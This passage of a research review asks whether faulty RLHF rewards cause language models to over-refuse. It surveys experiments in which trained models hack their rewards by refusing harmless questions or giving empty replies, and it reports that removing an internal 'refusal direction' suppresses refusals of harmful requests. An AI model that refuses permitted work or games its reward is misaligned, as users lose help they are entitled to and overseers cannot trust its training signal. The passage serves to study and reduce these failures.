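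Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, report clearly unwarranted refusals. They trained reward models on HH and used them to train four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The prompts came equally from the helpful and harmless parts of HH.

In the paper's examples, a model trained without a KL penalty refused to give information about chinchillas as pets, explain how to put out food for wild deer, or say whether cars imported from Japan or South Korea are more valuable than others. It justified the refusal about cars by appealing to human rights, then repeatedly urged the user to seek mental health support. The model had answered all three questions before reinforcement learning, and a version trained against the same reward model with a KL penalty also answered them.

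The refusals therefore appeared during reinforcement learning, when the policy was free to move far from its starting point. This fits over-optimisation, as does the timing of the decline in quality. When GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting models, the models trained without a KL penalty won much less often late in training than earlier. Stopping training when too many responses became statistical outliers compared with the starting model's produced better models than either training to the end or adding a KL penalty. The reward model was apparently good enough to guide early training but not later training. These results cover the overall quality of responses, though, and the late models were also repetitive.

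The examples do not show that the reward model scored the refusals above the answers. Refusing often earns a high reward on prompts from the harmless part of HH, and the policy could have generalised from those prompts to questions about chinchillas and deer without being rewarded for refusing them. Scoring both replies to the chinchilla question with the reward model would help distinguish these explanations. A higher score for the refusal would mean that the policy was exploiting an error in the reward model, while a lower score would suggest that the refusal had generalised from other prompts.

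To find reward hacking on a larger scale, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check each response for severe repetition, straying far from the question, and over-cautiousness, which they defined as refusing to answer a general question directly because of excessive concern about safety. GPT-4 gave one verdict for all three faults, so the results contain no separate rate of over-refusal. It was also given only the question and the response, without the reward, so a positive verdict means that a response resembles known examples of reward hacking, not that it became common because it scored well.

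The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as too cautious. When the user asked "Do you have a lot of sex?", the researchers' improved model refused, said it was wrong to encourage abusive behaviour, and advised the user to seek help. It could have said it was an AI. Yet the comment beside this reply praises it as a strong ethical response. If the researchers apply the same standard elsewhere, their comparisons may miss some needless refusals.

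### Training on dangerous requests alone

A reward can teach a model to refuse harmless questions even if it is never used to score responses to them. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, developed TARS, a method that trains a model to reason about whether a request is dangerous before responding. They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lightly on examples of such reasoning. Their first reinforcement learning runs used only harmful prompts and a reward for safety.

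An automatic moderation service rated each final answer from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm. The reward was 1 if every rating was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest rating. A model could therefore earn the full reward without working out what was wrong with a request or offering a safe alternative. For example, it could give a blank reply, or answer a request for a Molotov cocktail by saying that cocktails are sweet.

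The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse by default. When Kim and colleagues asked it how to shoot a goal in football, a safe prompt from XSTest, it reasoned briefly that the user might want to injure another player, and refused. They call this reward hacking. In this report's terms, it is a reward specification error, like the one in the Qwen team's similar experiment with Qwen3-4B.

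The training prompts in these runs were all harmful, so no reward favoured refusing the football question. The habit of refusing must have spread from the dangerous prompts. It is unlikely to have come from the fine-tuning examples, whose prompts were also all harmful, because the model refused fewer harmless prompts after fine-tuning than before it. The TARS runs are better evidence than the Qwen experiment that this kind of training leads to over-refusal, because it is unclear how many of the refusals in the Qwen experiment were needless.

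Kim and colleagues then added harmless prompts, half of them ordinary requests and half "ambiguous" ones from OR-Bench, which look dangerous but are not. A general-purpose reward model scored the responses to these prompts, so a helpful answer now received a higher reward than a refusal. The researchers trained separate models on sets of 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. Models trained on a larger share of harmful prompts resisted attacks better but refused more of XSTest's safe prompts and reasoned at less length.

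This gradual response is strong evidence that the mix affects over-refusal, since the total number of prompts and the training method stayed the same. The effect was largely specific to reinforcement learning, as over-refusal hardly changed with the harmful share in models trained on the same prompts by supervised fine-tuning or a variant of DPO. But harmless prompts always came with a reward for helpfulness, so the comparison doesn't show whether the prompts would have reduced over-refusal without that reward.

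Models trained with the ambiguous prompts refused less than models trained with only ordinary harmless ones, and were about as safe. With only ordinary harmless prompts, a model can learn to answer questions about souvenirs and still refuse any request containing the word "shoot". Ambiguous prompts discourage this because they use such words in harmless requests, where refusing gets little reward.

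### A reward designed to favour refusal

Yao and colleagues' main experiment used questions about images, some that the model should answer and some that it should refuse. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, on examples that were 88% benign, so that they would start out inclined to answer. They then applied reinforcement learning with rewards based on fixed rules. Two of these rewards matter most here. The "outcome-only" reward depends on whether the prompt is benign, dangerous or ambiguous, and on whether the response contains a stock refusal phrase. The "answer-aware" reward also gives up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference response. The table shows the points for refusing and answering, excluding points for matching words and small adjustments for length and repetition.

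| Type of prompt | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

Under the outcome-only reward, refusing is worth 1.5 points more than answering on every ambiguous prompt. The reference responses to these prompts were answers with a brief safety note, so by the researchers' own standard the model should have answered. The researchers introduced this reward specification error deliberately, so the experiment can show how models respond to such a reward, but not whether developers' rewards have the same fault.

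The outcome-only reward ranks answering and refusing correctly on benign and dangerous prompts, but it can still favour needless refusal if the model cannot tell them apart. If a prompt has a probability p of being dangerous, refusing scores 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average and answering scores the same amount with the opposite sign, so refusing is better when p is above one third. The reward also deducts 0.01 points per word, which lowers the threshold to about 23% if a refusal has 10 words and an answer has 100. In the training set without ambiguous prompts, 36% of the prompts were dangerous, so a model that could not tell the two kinds apart would have scored higher by refusing everything than by answering everything.

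The main measure of failure was the Reward Hacking Rate, the share of responses that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified as hacking. That model received the image, the question, the type of prompt and the reference response. The next table shows the rates for clearly benign or clearly dangerous prompts, which the researchers call clean data.

| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward |
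|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less, perhaps because they were better at recognising dangerous prompts. The answer-aware reward reduced hacking at every size. When both the training and test data included ambiguous prompts, the smallest model's hacking rate rose to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and 30.6% under the answer-aware one.

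None of these figures is a rate of over-refusal, because the judge counted generic and irrelevant answers as hacking along with needless refusals. The outcome-only reward encourages those answers too. On a benign prompt, it gives about 1.54 points to a six-word remark with no refusal phrase, but only 0.6 to a careful 100-word answer. Some of the hacking on benign prompts may therefore have been short, empty replies rather than refusals.

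The researchers measured refusal separately. Models refused more often when the data included ambiguous prompts, especially under the outcome-only reward. The overall refusal rate includes correct refusals, but these cannot explain the increase, because dangerous prompts made up 25% of the clean test set and only 16% of the test set with ambiguous prompts. A model that refused only dangerous prompts would have refused less often on the second set. This is good evidence that the outcome-only reward led to more needless refusals.

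The extra hacking on ambiguous data may have occurred because those prompts were harder to answer well, although Yao and colleagues attribute it to the reward's bias rather than to difficulty. Adding ambiguous prompts raised the smallest model's hacking rate by 5.5 points under the outcome-only reward and by 5.1 points under the answer-aware reward, which favours answering those prompts. If the 2 reward points for refusing had been the main cause, the increase should have been much smaller once the researchers removed them.

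Most of the improvement from the answer-aware reward probably did not come from correcting the scores on ambiguous prompts. For the smallest model, the new reward lowered hacking by 17.1 points on the clean data, which contain no ambiguous prompts, and by 17.5 points on the other data. The reward it gives for matching the reference response is a more likely cause, because neither an empty reply nor a needless refusal would match that response well.

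### Did training create the failures?

Some of a model's failures after reinforcement learning may have existed before it. To separate old failures from new ones, Yao and colleagues introduced the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR). It is the share of the trained model's responses that are hacking, counting only prompts on which the training reward scores the trained model's response above the starting model's. Suppose a trained model hacks on 40 of 100 prompts, a Reward Hacking Rate of 40%. If its responses score higher than the starting model's on 50 of the 100 prompts, and 25 of those 50 responses are hacking, the NRFR is 50%.

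When the NRFR is higher than the overall hacking rate, hacking is more common among responses whose reward went up than among responses in general. On clean data, this was true of both the smallest and the largest model, under both rewards. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning created failures. But the NRFR does not take into account whether the starting model's response was good. If the starting model refused a benign question at length and the trained model refused it more briefly, the per-word deduction would shrink, the reward would rise, and an old failure would count as newly rewarded. Restricting the calculation to prompts that the starting model handled well would avoid this.

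The judge also scored both models' responses from 0 to 10, and this direct comparison of quality is more convincing. Under the outcome-only reward, the average score fell by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest, and 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than before. Training therefore lowered the quality of responses, although these scores don't separate needless refusals from other faults. Under the answer-aware reward, the average improved at every size, but 26.4% of the largest model's responses still got worse.

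In a final stress test, the researchers used a reward that ignored the question. It gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for length. A fully optimised model would give almost nothing but the 5-point sentence, according to the formula for the best policy with the KL penalty set at 0.04. The actual hacking rate was 48–53% under GRPO, which compares each response with the average for its group and rescales the difference, and 67–68% under RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others. GRPO had evidently stopped well short of the optimum, so two developers using the same bad reward but different algorithms could end up with quite different refusal rates.

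A larger model was not always safer here. Under RLOO, the share of benign prompts on which the response got worse rose from 79.5% with 2 billion parameters to 86.1% with 8 billion. Being able to recognise a harmless question helps a model under the outcome-only reward, which favours answering benign prompts, but not under a reward that favours refusing all of them.

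## Does changing the reward reduce over-refusal?

Researchers have reduced over-refusal by changing the reward, and in a few experiments they changed nothing else. Those experiments show that the reward affected how often the model refused harmless requests. They do not always show that a faulty reward caused the refusals, because a new reward can also suppress refusals the model learned in another way. The evidence is weaker when researchers also change the example responses, the training prompts or the starting model.

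Two experiments described earlier meet only part of this standard. Yao and colleagues tested an answer-aware reward, but their main results combine needless refusals with other failures. Movva and colleagues relabelled LMArena pairs but did not go on to train a policy.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Annotators whose instructions leave gaps may fall back on personal biases, which can make the trained model too cautious or judgemental. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI, where some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing such problems often means relabelling data or collecting more.

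Mu and colleagues instead wrote down rules and had an LLM grader apply them during reinforcement learning. They first decided whether each category of request should get an answer, a brief refusal, or, for someone considering self-harm, a sympathetic reply that declines to describe methods. They then listed simple propositions about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, or criticises the user.

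The grader reads the request and the response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1. The rules also group the propositions into five classes of response, from ideal to disallowed, and the grader's answers give a probability for each class. A statement of inability to comply counts in favour of a response to a request for a bomb recipe, and against a response to a question about baseball. The total reward is

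total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where each φ is one of these probabilities and each w is a weight. For requests that the model should answer, there are 18 such terms.

To fit the weights, the researchers generated four responses of differing quality to each of several thousand prompts. They adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, a better response outscored a worse one by at least 1 point. For example, if the helpfulness reward gives a needless refusal 2.0 points and a good answer 1.5, the rules must add at least 1.5 points more to the answer than to the refusal. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

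The researchers compared three models of about GPT-4's size. One had no safety training, one learned from human safety data, and one used the rules. Team members judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a model that does badly on either scores poorly overall.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
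|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human safety data refused 15.3% of harmless requests, including one about how to steal a base in baseball, while the model trained with rules refused 3.0%. The helpfulness-only model's combined score is misleadingly high because only 70 of the 353 test prompts called for a refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found disallowed content in 31% of the helpfulness-only model's responses, compared with 4% for the model trained with rules and 0.2% for the one trained on human safety data.

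Comparing these three models does not isolate the effect of the reward, because they were also fine-tuned on different supervised examples. Mu and colleagues ran better-controlled comparisons on smaller models, all trained on the same prompts during reinforcement learning. The headings for safety and over-refusal in their appendix appear to be swapped, so the figures below are labeled to match the paper's text.

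| Safety examples in fine-tuning | Reward | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Helpfulness and human safety labels | 24.7% | 0.7% |
| Human | The same, plus rules | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Synthetic | Helpfulness | 4.4% | 10.8% |
| Synthetic | Helpfulness, plus rules | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| None | Helpfulness, plus rules | 11.2% | 4.2% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the reward mattered. After supervised fine-tuning on the human examples, the model refused 11.3% of harmless requests. Reinforcement learning with the human-labelled reward raised this rate to 24.7%, but adding the rules to the same reward brought it down to 8.3%. Both runs used the same starting model and prompts, so the 16-point gap must come from the reward. The researchers also report that the rate fell by about 10 points when they added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated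 safety data.

The rules did not reduce refusals in every case. When the original reward measured only helpfulness, adding them halved the share of unsafe responses but left over-refusal about the same (the difference between 4.4% and 6.3% is within the margin of error). The example responses also affected over-refusal. With the same reward, a model that had imitated the synthetic safety examples refused 6.3% of harmless requests, compared with 11.2% for one that had imitated no safety examples.

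The human-labelled reward model in these comparisons was OpenAI's second attempt. A policy trained with the first refused every harmless request in the test set. Annotators had rated several responses to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a badly rated refusal among their responses, so the data contained three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. This imbalance was enough to cause the over-refusal, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers replaced a weaker response to each harmless prompt with a refusal and retrained, and the next policy no longer refused everything.

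This failure arose because the data lacked most of the comparisons needed to train the reward model on when refusing is wrong. It could have happened even if annotators never preferred a needless refusal. On average, the first reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. A near-tie would not by itself raise the refusal rate, so the policy may have learned to refuse from dangerous prompts, where refusing clearly scored best, and then refused harmless ones too because doing so reduced its reward only slightly.

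In another test, Mu and colleagues varied the size of the grader while keeping the policy's size, examples and prompts the same. With the smallest grader, the reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on harmless requests and 5% on requests that called for a brief refusal. With the largest, the figures were 1.5% and 0.3%. Over-refusal fell as the grader grew, which is consistent with errors in scoring harmless requests causing some of the refusals.

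### Separate scores for safety and helpfulness

Rule-based rewards add a safety score to a helpfulness score. An earlier method, *Safe RLHF* (2023), trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, annotators also judge the two qualities separately, so they do not have to decide whether a useless refusal is better overall than a helpful but slightly risky answer.

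Training maximises the average reward, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average cost below a limit. In effect, the policy maximises

reward − λ × cost

where training raises λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. Once the model is safe enough, extra caution earns less. But the limit applies only to harm, so false alarms by the cost model can still favour refusal.

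Later variants make the safety limit stricter or apply it at a different stage, but they don't add a limit on needless refusals. The 2025 method requires high confidence that the model meets the safety limit, which might encourage more caution. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes a response. If that method reduced over-refusal, that would be little evidence of how the model had learned to refuse.

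OpenAI developed rule-based rewards for GPT-4 and safe-completion training for GPT-5, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Under the older refusal training, the model judged the user's intent and then either complied or refused, and the reward depended on whether it made the right choice. Safe-completion training scores the response itself. One reward model rates its helpfulness, h, and another its safety, s, both from 0 to 1, and the final reward is

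h × s

Suppose a user asks for the exact electrical settings to ignite a firework, without saying why. With invented scores, a full answer (h = 0.9, s = 0.2) would get a reward of 0.18, a flat refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) would get 0.1, and general safety guidance (h = 0.6, s = 1) would get 0.6. On a plainly harmless question, a good answer would get 0.9 and a refusal 0.1. But if the safety model wrongly gave the good answer a safety score of 0.1, its reward would fall to 0.09, slightly below the refusal's.

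*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a reward that could still favor answering when a safety classifier wrongly flags the answer as unsafe. On sensitive prompts that the model should answer, a response earns 1 point for complying and 0.5 for being safe. If the two terms are added, a wrongly flagged answer earns 1 point, while a refusal earns 0.5. However, an answer that is actually unsafe would earn the same 1 point. The method also trains the model to look up safety rules before it responds, so its results cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

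To test safe-completions, OpenAI trained two models in the same way as its o4-mini, except that one had refusal training and the other safe-completion training. An automatic grader rated their responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. It scored the helpfulness of safe responses from 1, for a reply of no value such as a flat refusal, to 4, for a complete answer. Safe-completion training raised helpfulness by a small but significant amount on benign prompts and on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It raised helpfulness by more than 1 point on malicious prompts. The safe-completion model was also safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others.

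Human reviewers also compared the two models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. Comparing GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3, gave similar results, but those models differ in many other ways.

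The evidence in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* is stronger for more useful responses than for fewer needless refusals. The largest gain was on malicious prompts, which a model should usually decline, and the new model declined them more constructively. The automatic helpfulness scores also exclude unsafe responses, which would lower the refusal-trained model's average if its most detailed answers were often unsafe. The human comparison avoids this problem, but it combines benign, dual-use and malicious prompts.

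OpenAI changed more than the reward. The new fine-tuning examples taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI also revised its rules on wrongdoing to permit general information the model would previously have refused to give. Some of the gain in helpfulness may therefore reflect more permissive rules rather than fewer over-refusals.

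### Rewards for parts of a response

An ordinary reward model's single score does not show which words made a response good or bad. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2025), Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained a reward model that writes text instead. It learns to write the chosen response in a preference pair when given the rejected one, and to repeat the chosen response when given that.

Reinforcement learning compares the policy's response, token by token, with what this reward model would write. The policy earns 1 point for each matching token up to the first difference. After that, it loses a point for each token that differs and earns nothing for those that match.

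The method was meant to prevent a model from collapsing into stock refusals during safety training. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF with an ordinary reward model and with the new one, using the same preference data. The ordinary reward lowered the average helpfulness score, assigned by a separate model, from −2.65 to −12.23. The standard deviation fell from 3.49 to 1.25, which is consistent with the policy giving similar refusals to most prompts. With the new reward, the average was −4.03. The new reward also improved safety more. GPT-4 judged its responses safer than the starting model's 81% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary reward.

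The labels therefore did not make the collapse inevitable. But this does not show that the ordinary reward model had scored refusals too high, because the new reward also pulls the policy towards the wording of the chosen responses, much as supervised fine-tuning does. Giving the policy a score for each token also mattered. For the smaller Gemma 2B, the average helpfulness score was −9.57 with the ordinary reward and −4.14 with the new one, but −9.16 when the researchers gave the policy only the sum of the new reward's token scores. These scores measure over-refusal only indirectly, since a correct refusal of a dangerous request may also receive a low helpfulness score.

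Kim and Kumar divide the reward between a model's reasoning and its final answer. On harmful prompts, their model, SEAR, receives up to 0.3 points for harmful content in its reasoning and up to 1 point for a safe answer. The idea is that thinking through the dangerous reading of a request first will make the model better at telling it from an innocent one. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a score from a general reward model, which encourages helpful answers, and a score from GPT-5-mini, which judges whether the response is a refusal.

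The researchers compared SEAR with two alternatives that used the same starting model, data and reward models. Each result is for a model made by averaging the weights from four training runs. The score combines resistance to attacks with the share of alarming but harmless prompts that the model answered. A model rewarded only for its final answers scored 0.892. A model whose whole response received the sum of the reasoning and answer rewards scored 0.910. SEAR, which gives the reasoning and the answer their own separate rewards, scored 0.930.

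The gain came from rewarding harmful reasoning and keeping that reward separate from the one for the answer. The refusal judge does not explain the gain, because all three models were trained with it. When the researchers combined the two rewards, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Kim and Kumar conclude that this made over-refusal worse, although the model trained with the combined reward still scored higher overall than the one trained with the answer reward alone.

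The rise in the combined score from 0.892 to 0.930 also does not show how much over-refusal fell. The score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so a model could reach about 0.93 with 93% on both measures, or with perfect resistance to attacks and only 85% compliance. A model that refused everything could still score 0.71, but would score zero on the harmonic mean that Mu and colleagues use.

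### Why a successful remedy need not reveal the cause

Suppose two models each refuse 20% of harmless requests after reinforcement learning with β at 0.1. The first learned to refuse during supervised fine-tuning, and its reward is the same for refusals and answers. The second refused only 2% after fine-tuning, but its reward is wrongly 0.25 points higher for refusals than for answers. The developer retrains both from the same starting points, with a bonus of 0.3 points for answering harmless requests. The formula for the best policy gives a new refusal rate of about 1.2% for both. The bonus corrects a faulty reward in the second model, but in the first it offsets a tendency learned during fine-tuning.

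In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and then added a term that made it imitate safe responses to harmful prompts. The imitation made the model safer but raised its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 10.2% to 14.4%.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first changed the reward for harmless prompts to the lower of the response's safety score and its average score for safety, usefulness and honesty. For example, a refusal with scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.7 would get a reward of 0.6, while an answer with 0.9 on all three would get 0.9. On safety alone, the refusal would have scored higher. This change alone cut over-refusal to 6.6%. The second remedy kept the old reward but added an extra KL penalty for harmless prompts only, and alone it cut over-refusal to 7.8%. Using both cut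 it to 1.2%.

The difference between 6.6% and 7.8% is about three of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. A researcher might have blamed either the old reward or the model's drift from its original behaviour, depending on whether they had tried only the new reward or only the penalty. The new reward also brought over-refusal below its level before the imitation was added, even though the model was still imitating the same examples. The new reward probably offset some of the refusals the model had learned from them.

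The effect also depends on the starting model. When Chen and colleagues trained several models using GRPO without their changes, over-refusal stayed at 0.8% in Qwen3-4B but rose from 0.4% to 25.6% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A new reward could therefore greatly reduce over-refusal in one model but not in another that had little to reduce.

The same caution applies to remedies that leave the reward unchanged. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes over-refusal to pretraining, in which models learn to treat alarming but harmless prompts as similar to dangerous ones. In the paper, training models to separate the two kinds of prompt reduced over-refusal. But a faulty reward could have taught models to refuse dangerous-looking prompts, and better separation could keep those refusals from spreading to harmless ones. The remedy's success therefore does not rule out a fault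 in the reward.

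## Can over-refusal arise without a faulty reward?

Over-refusal can arise without a faulty reward, and researchers have produced it in models trained with no reward. A model may imitate refusals too broadly, or learn to refuse dangerous requests and then also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. A developer may accept some needless refusals to prevent worse harm. A filter or a cautious instruction may block a request that the model would otherwise have answered. Many observations fit both these explanations and a faulty reward.

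### Imitating refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, depending on the version. The safety examples were requests designed to provoke harmful replies, paired with responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, most of which were refusals. The model was trained only to imitate these responses, without a reward.

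Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model much less harmful, but needless refusals grew with the number of examples. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training data, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspect the training data contained too few examples like those in XSTest.

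Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found a similar problem in four models newer than LLaMA 7B. They combined 256 examples from the same safety dataset with 1,024 ordinary ones, then varied only the wording of the safety responses. A typical safety response contained a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied after training on each version. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are collections of harmful requests.

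| Safety responses in training | Safe XSTest prompts | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then explanation | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
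| Explanation only, naming the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the stock refusal raised compliance with safe prompts from 39% to 71% and made the model slightly less safe. The requests were the same in every version, so the difference must come from the form of the responses. Opening with "Thank you for asking!" caused almost as much over-refusal as opening with an apology, even though the phrase refuses nothing. A fixed opening is easy to learn because the model only has to identify which prompts call for it, and an alarming word in the prompt is usually enough for that. An explanation that starts by naming the crime has a different opening for each request, so the model has to rely more on what the user is asking for.

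Kim and Kim also tested this more directly by adding the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word, such as "shoot", and giving the rest only an explanation. Compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, while it stayed at 88% or higher in the models trained with refusals attached to other words. The result for "money" was less clear. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen, so only 6 points of the drop, or three of the 50 test requests for that word, were specific to "money".

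Imitation does not always have this effect. In the TARS experiments described earlier, the share of harmful prompts made little difference to over-refusal under supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the harmless examples included requests that looked dangerous.

A faulty reward could have contributed indirectly, since GPT-3.5-turbo had learned to refuse through RLHF and the new models may have copied its mistakes. Some of the copied refusals were questionable, such as one that declined to list the worst insults. But copied mistakes cannot explain why over-refusal fell so much when Kim and Kim kept the requests and removed the stock phrases.

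A better reply is that developers usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which should remove the habit of refusing needlessly if the reward is right. As the earlier example of a bonus for answering showed, even a small advantage for answers can nearly eliminate a tendency learned during fine-tuning. Needless refusals that remain after reinforcement learning would suggest that the reward did not favour answering, or that this stage of training left out the kinds of questions the model refuses.

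Real training may not get that far, however. If a model refuses a question 95% of the time and the algorithm samples eight responses, all eight will be refusals 66% of the time. If the model refuses 99% of the time, that rises to 92%. When all eight are refusals, the algorithm compares them only with one another and has no higher-scoring answer to reinforce, so a habit of refusing learned by imitation can persist even when the reward is correct.

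Both explanations predict over-refusal when the data contain many dangerous requests and few harmless ones that resemble them. Bianchi and colleagues saw the same fault in a reward model trained to score harmfulness using only conversations meant to provoke harm, which rated ordinary helpful responses as harmful. A second version, trained with 2,000 helpful examples added, did not make this error. They used both models only for evaluation, but the first could have taught a policy to over-refuse if used as a reward. The models trained on Anthropic's HH data had imitated non-answers before learning from preferences, so either imitation or preference training could have taught them to refuse.

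### Refusals that spread from dangerous requests

A correct reward can lead to needless refusals on prompts it never scored. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a policy can detect two features of a prompt, real danger and the harmless phrase "help me create a video". At first neither feature affects its log-odds of refusing, which are −4 (a refusal rate of 1.8%). Every training prompt is dangerous and contains the phrase, and the reward correctly favours refusing. Training raises the log-odds on these prompts to +4 (a refusal rate of 98.2%).

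Because the two features always occur together in training, gradient descent splits the increase of 8 equally between them. A harmless request that contains the phrase now has log-odds of −4 + 4 = 0, so the policy refuses it half the time, even though every score in training was correct. In a real model, the split would depend on what the model had already learned. Rewards can correct the split only if training includes harmless prompts with the phrase or dangerous prompts without it.

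Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such harmless features refusal triggers. To find them, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help opening it and retrieving documents legally.

Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals largely removed declined 4% of these harmless requests. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it declined all of them. Even when harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it declined 71%. It declined 45% of looser rewrites that kept only the general idea. The model therefore refused harmless requests more often when they more closely resembled the harmful ones in training.

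Xue and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward that checks whether a response is harmful. When the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, refusals of JailbreakBench's benign requests rose from 10% to 67%, while refusals of school mathematics problems stayed at zero. When the researchers replaced Alpaca with 248 harmless requests made from the triggers, the model refused only 18% of JailbreakBench's benign requests. But it did not refuse 25% of SorryBench's harmful requests, compared with 8% with Alpaca.

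These figures come from a search for stock phrases, and the reward may have been faulty. If a refusal of an Alpaca request also passed the check for harm, the reward did not favour answering, which would be a specification error. The TARS experiments are better evidence because their reward did favour answering harmless prompts, yet models still over-refused more when none of those prompts looked dangerous.

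The harmless cue that triggers refusal can also be a question's position in the prompt. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model processes. They put two ordinary exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 refused 4% of the second questions before training with a supervised defence called StruQ and 90% afterwards, when it refused only 6% of the first questions. This is probably because attacks in the training data usually came late in the prompt, so the model learned to associate later text with attacks.

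SecAlign, another defence in the study, trains on preference pairs. It had a similar effect, with Llama 3 refusing 3.5% of the first questions and 34% of the second. The two explanations partly overlap here because methods like DPO have no separate reward model, so a policy that wrongly refuses the second question also has an implicit reward that wrongly favours refusing it. The labels can still be correct, since they only need to rank ignoring an attack above obeying it.

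### Refusal directions inside the model

Research on models' internal workings suggests how training on one request can change the response to another. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a list of numbers. Researchers find a "refusal direction" by averaging these lists over harmful requests that the model refused, then subtracting the average over harmless requests that it answered. Arditi and co-authors reported in 2024 that removing this direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it makes a model refuse harmless ones.

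Maskey, Dras and Naseem (*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, 2026) repeated the removal of the harmful-request direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. They then computed directions for needless refusals, such as declining to translate a dangerous-sounding sentence. These directions differed between tasks, and their average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harmful-request direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Removing the harmful-request direction reduced needless refusals, but reduced warranted ones more.

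Some of this difference may be unrelated to refusal. The harmful-request direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it reflects danger as well as refusal, while the directions for needless refusals come from comparisons among harmless requests.

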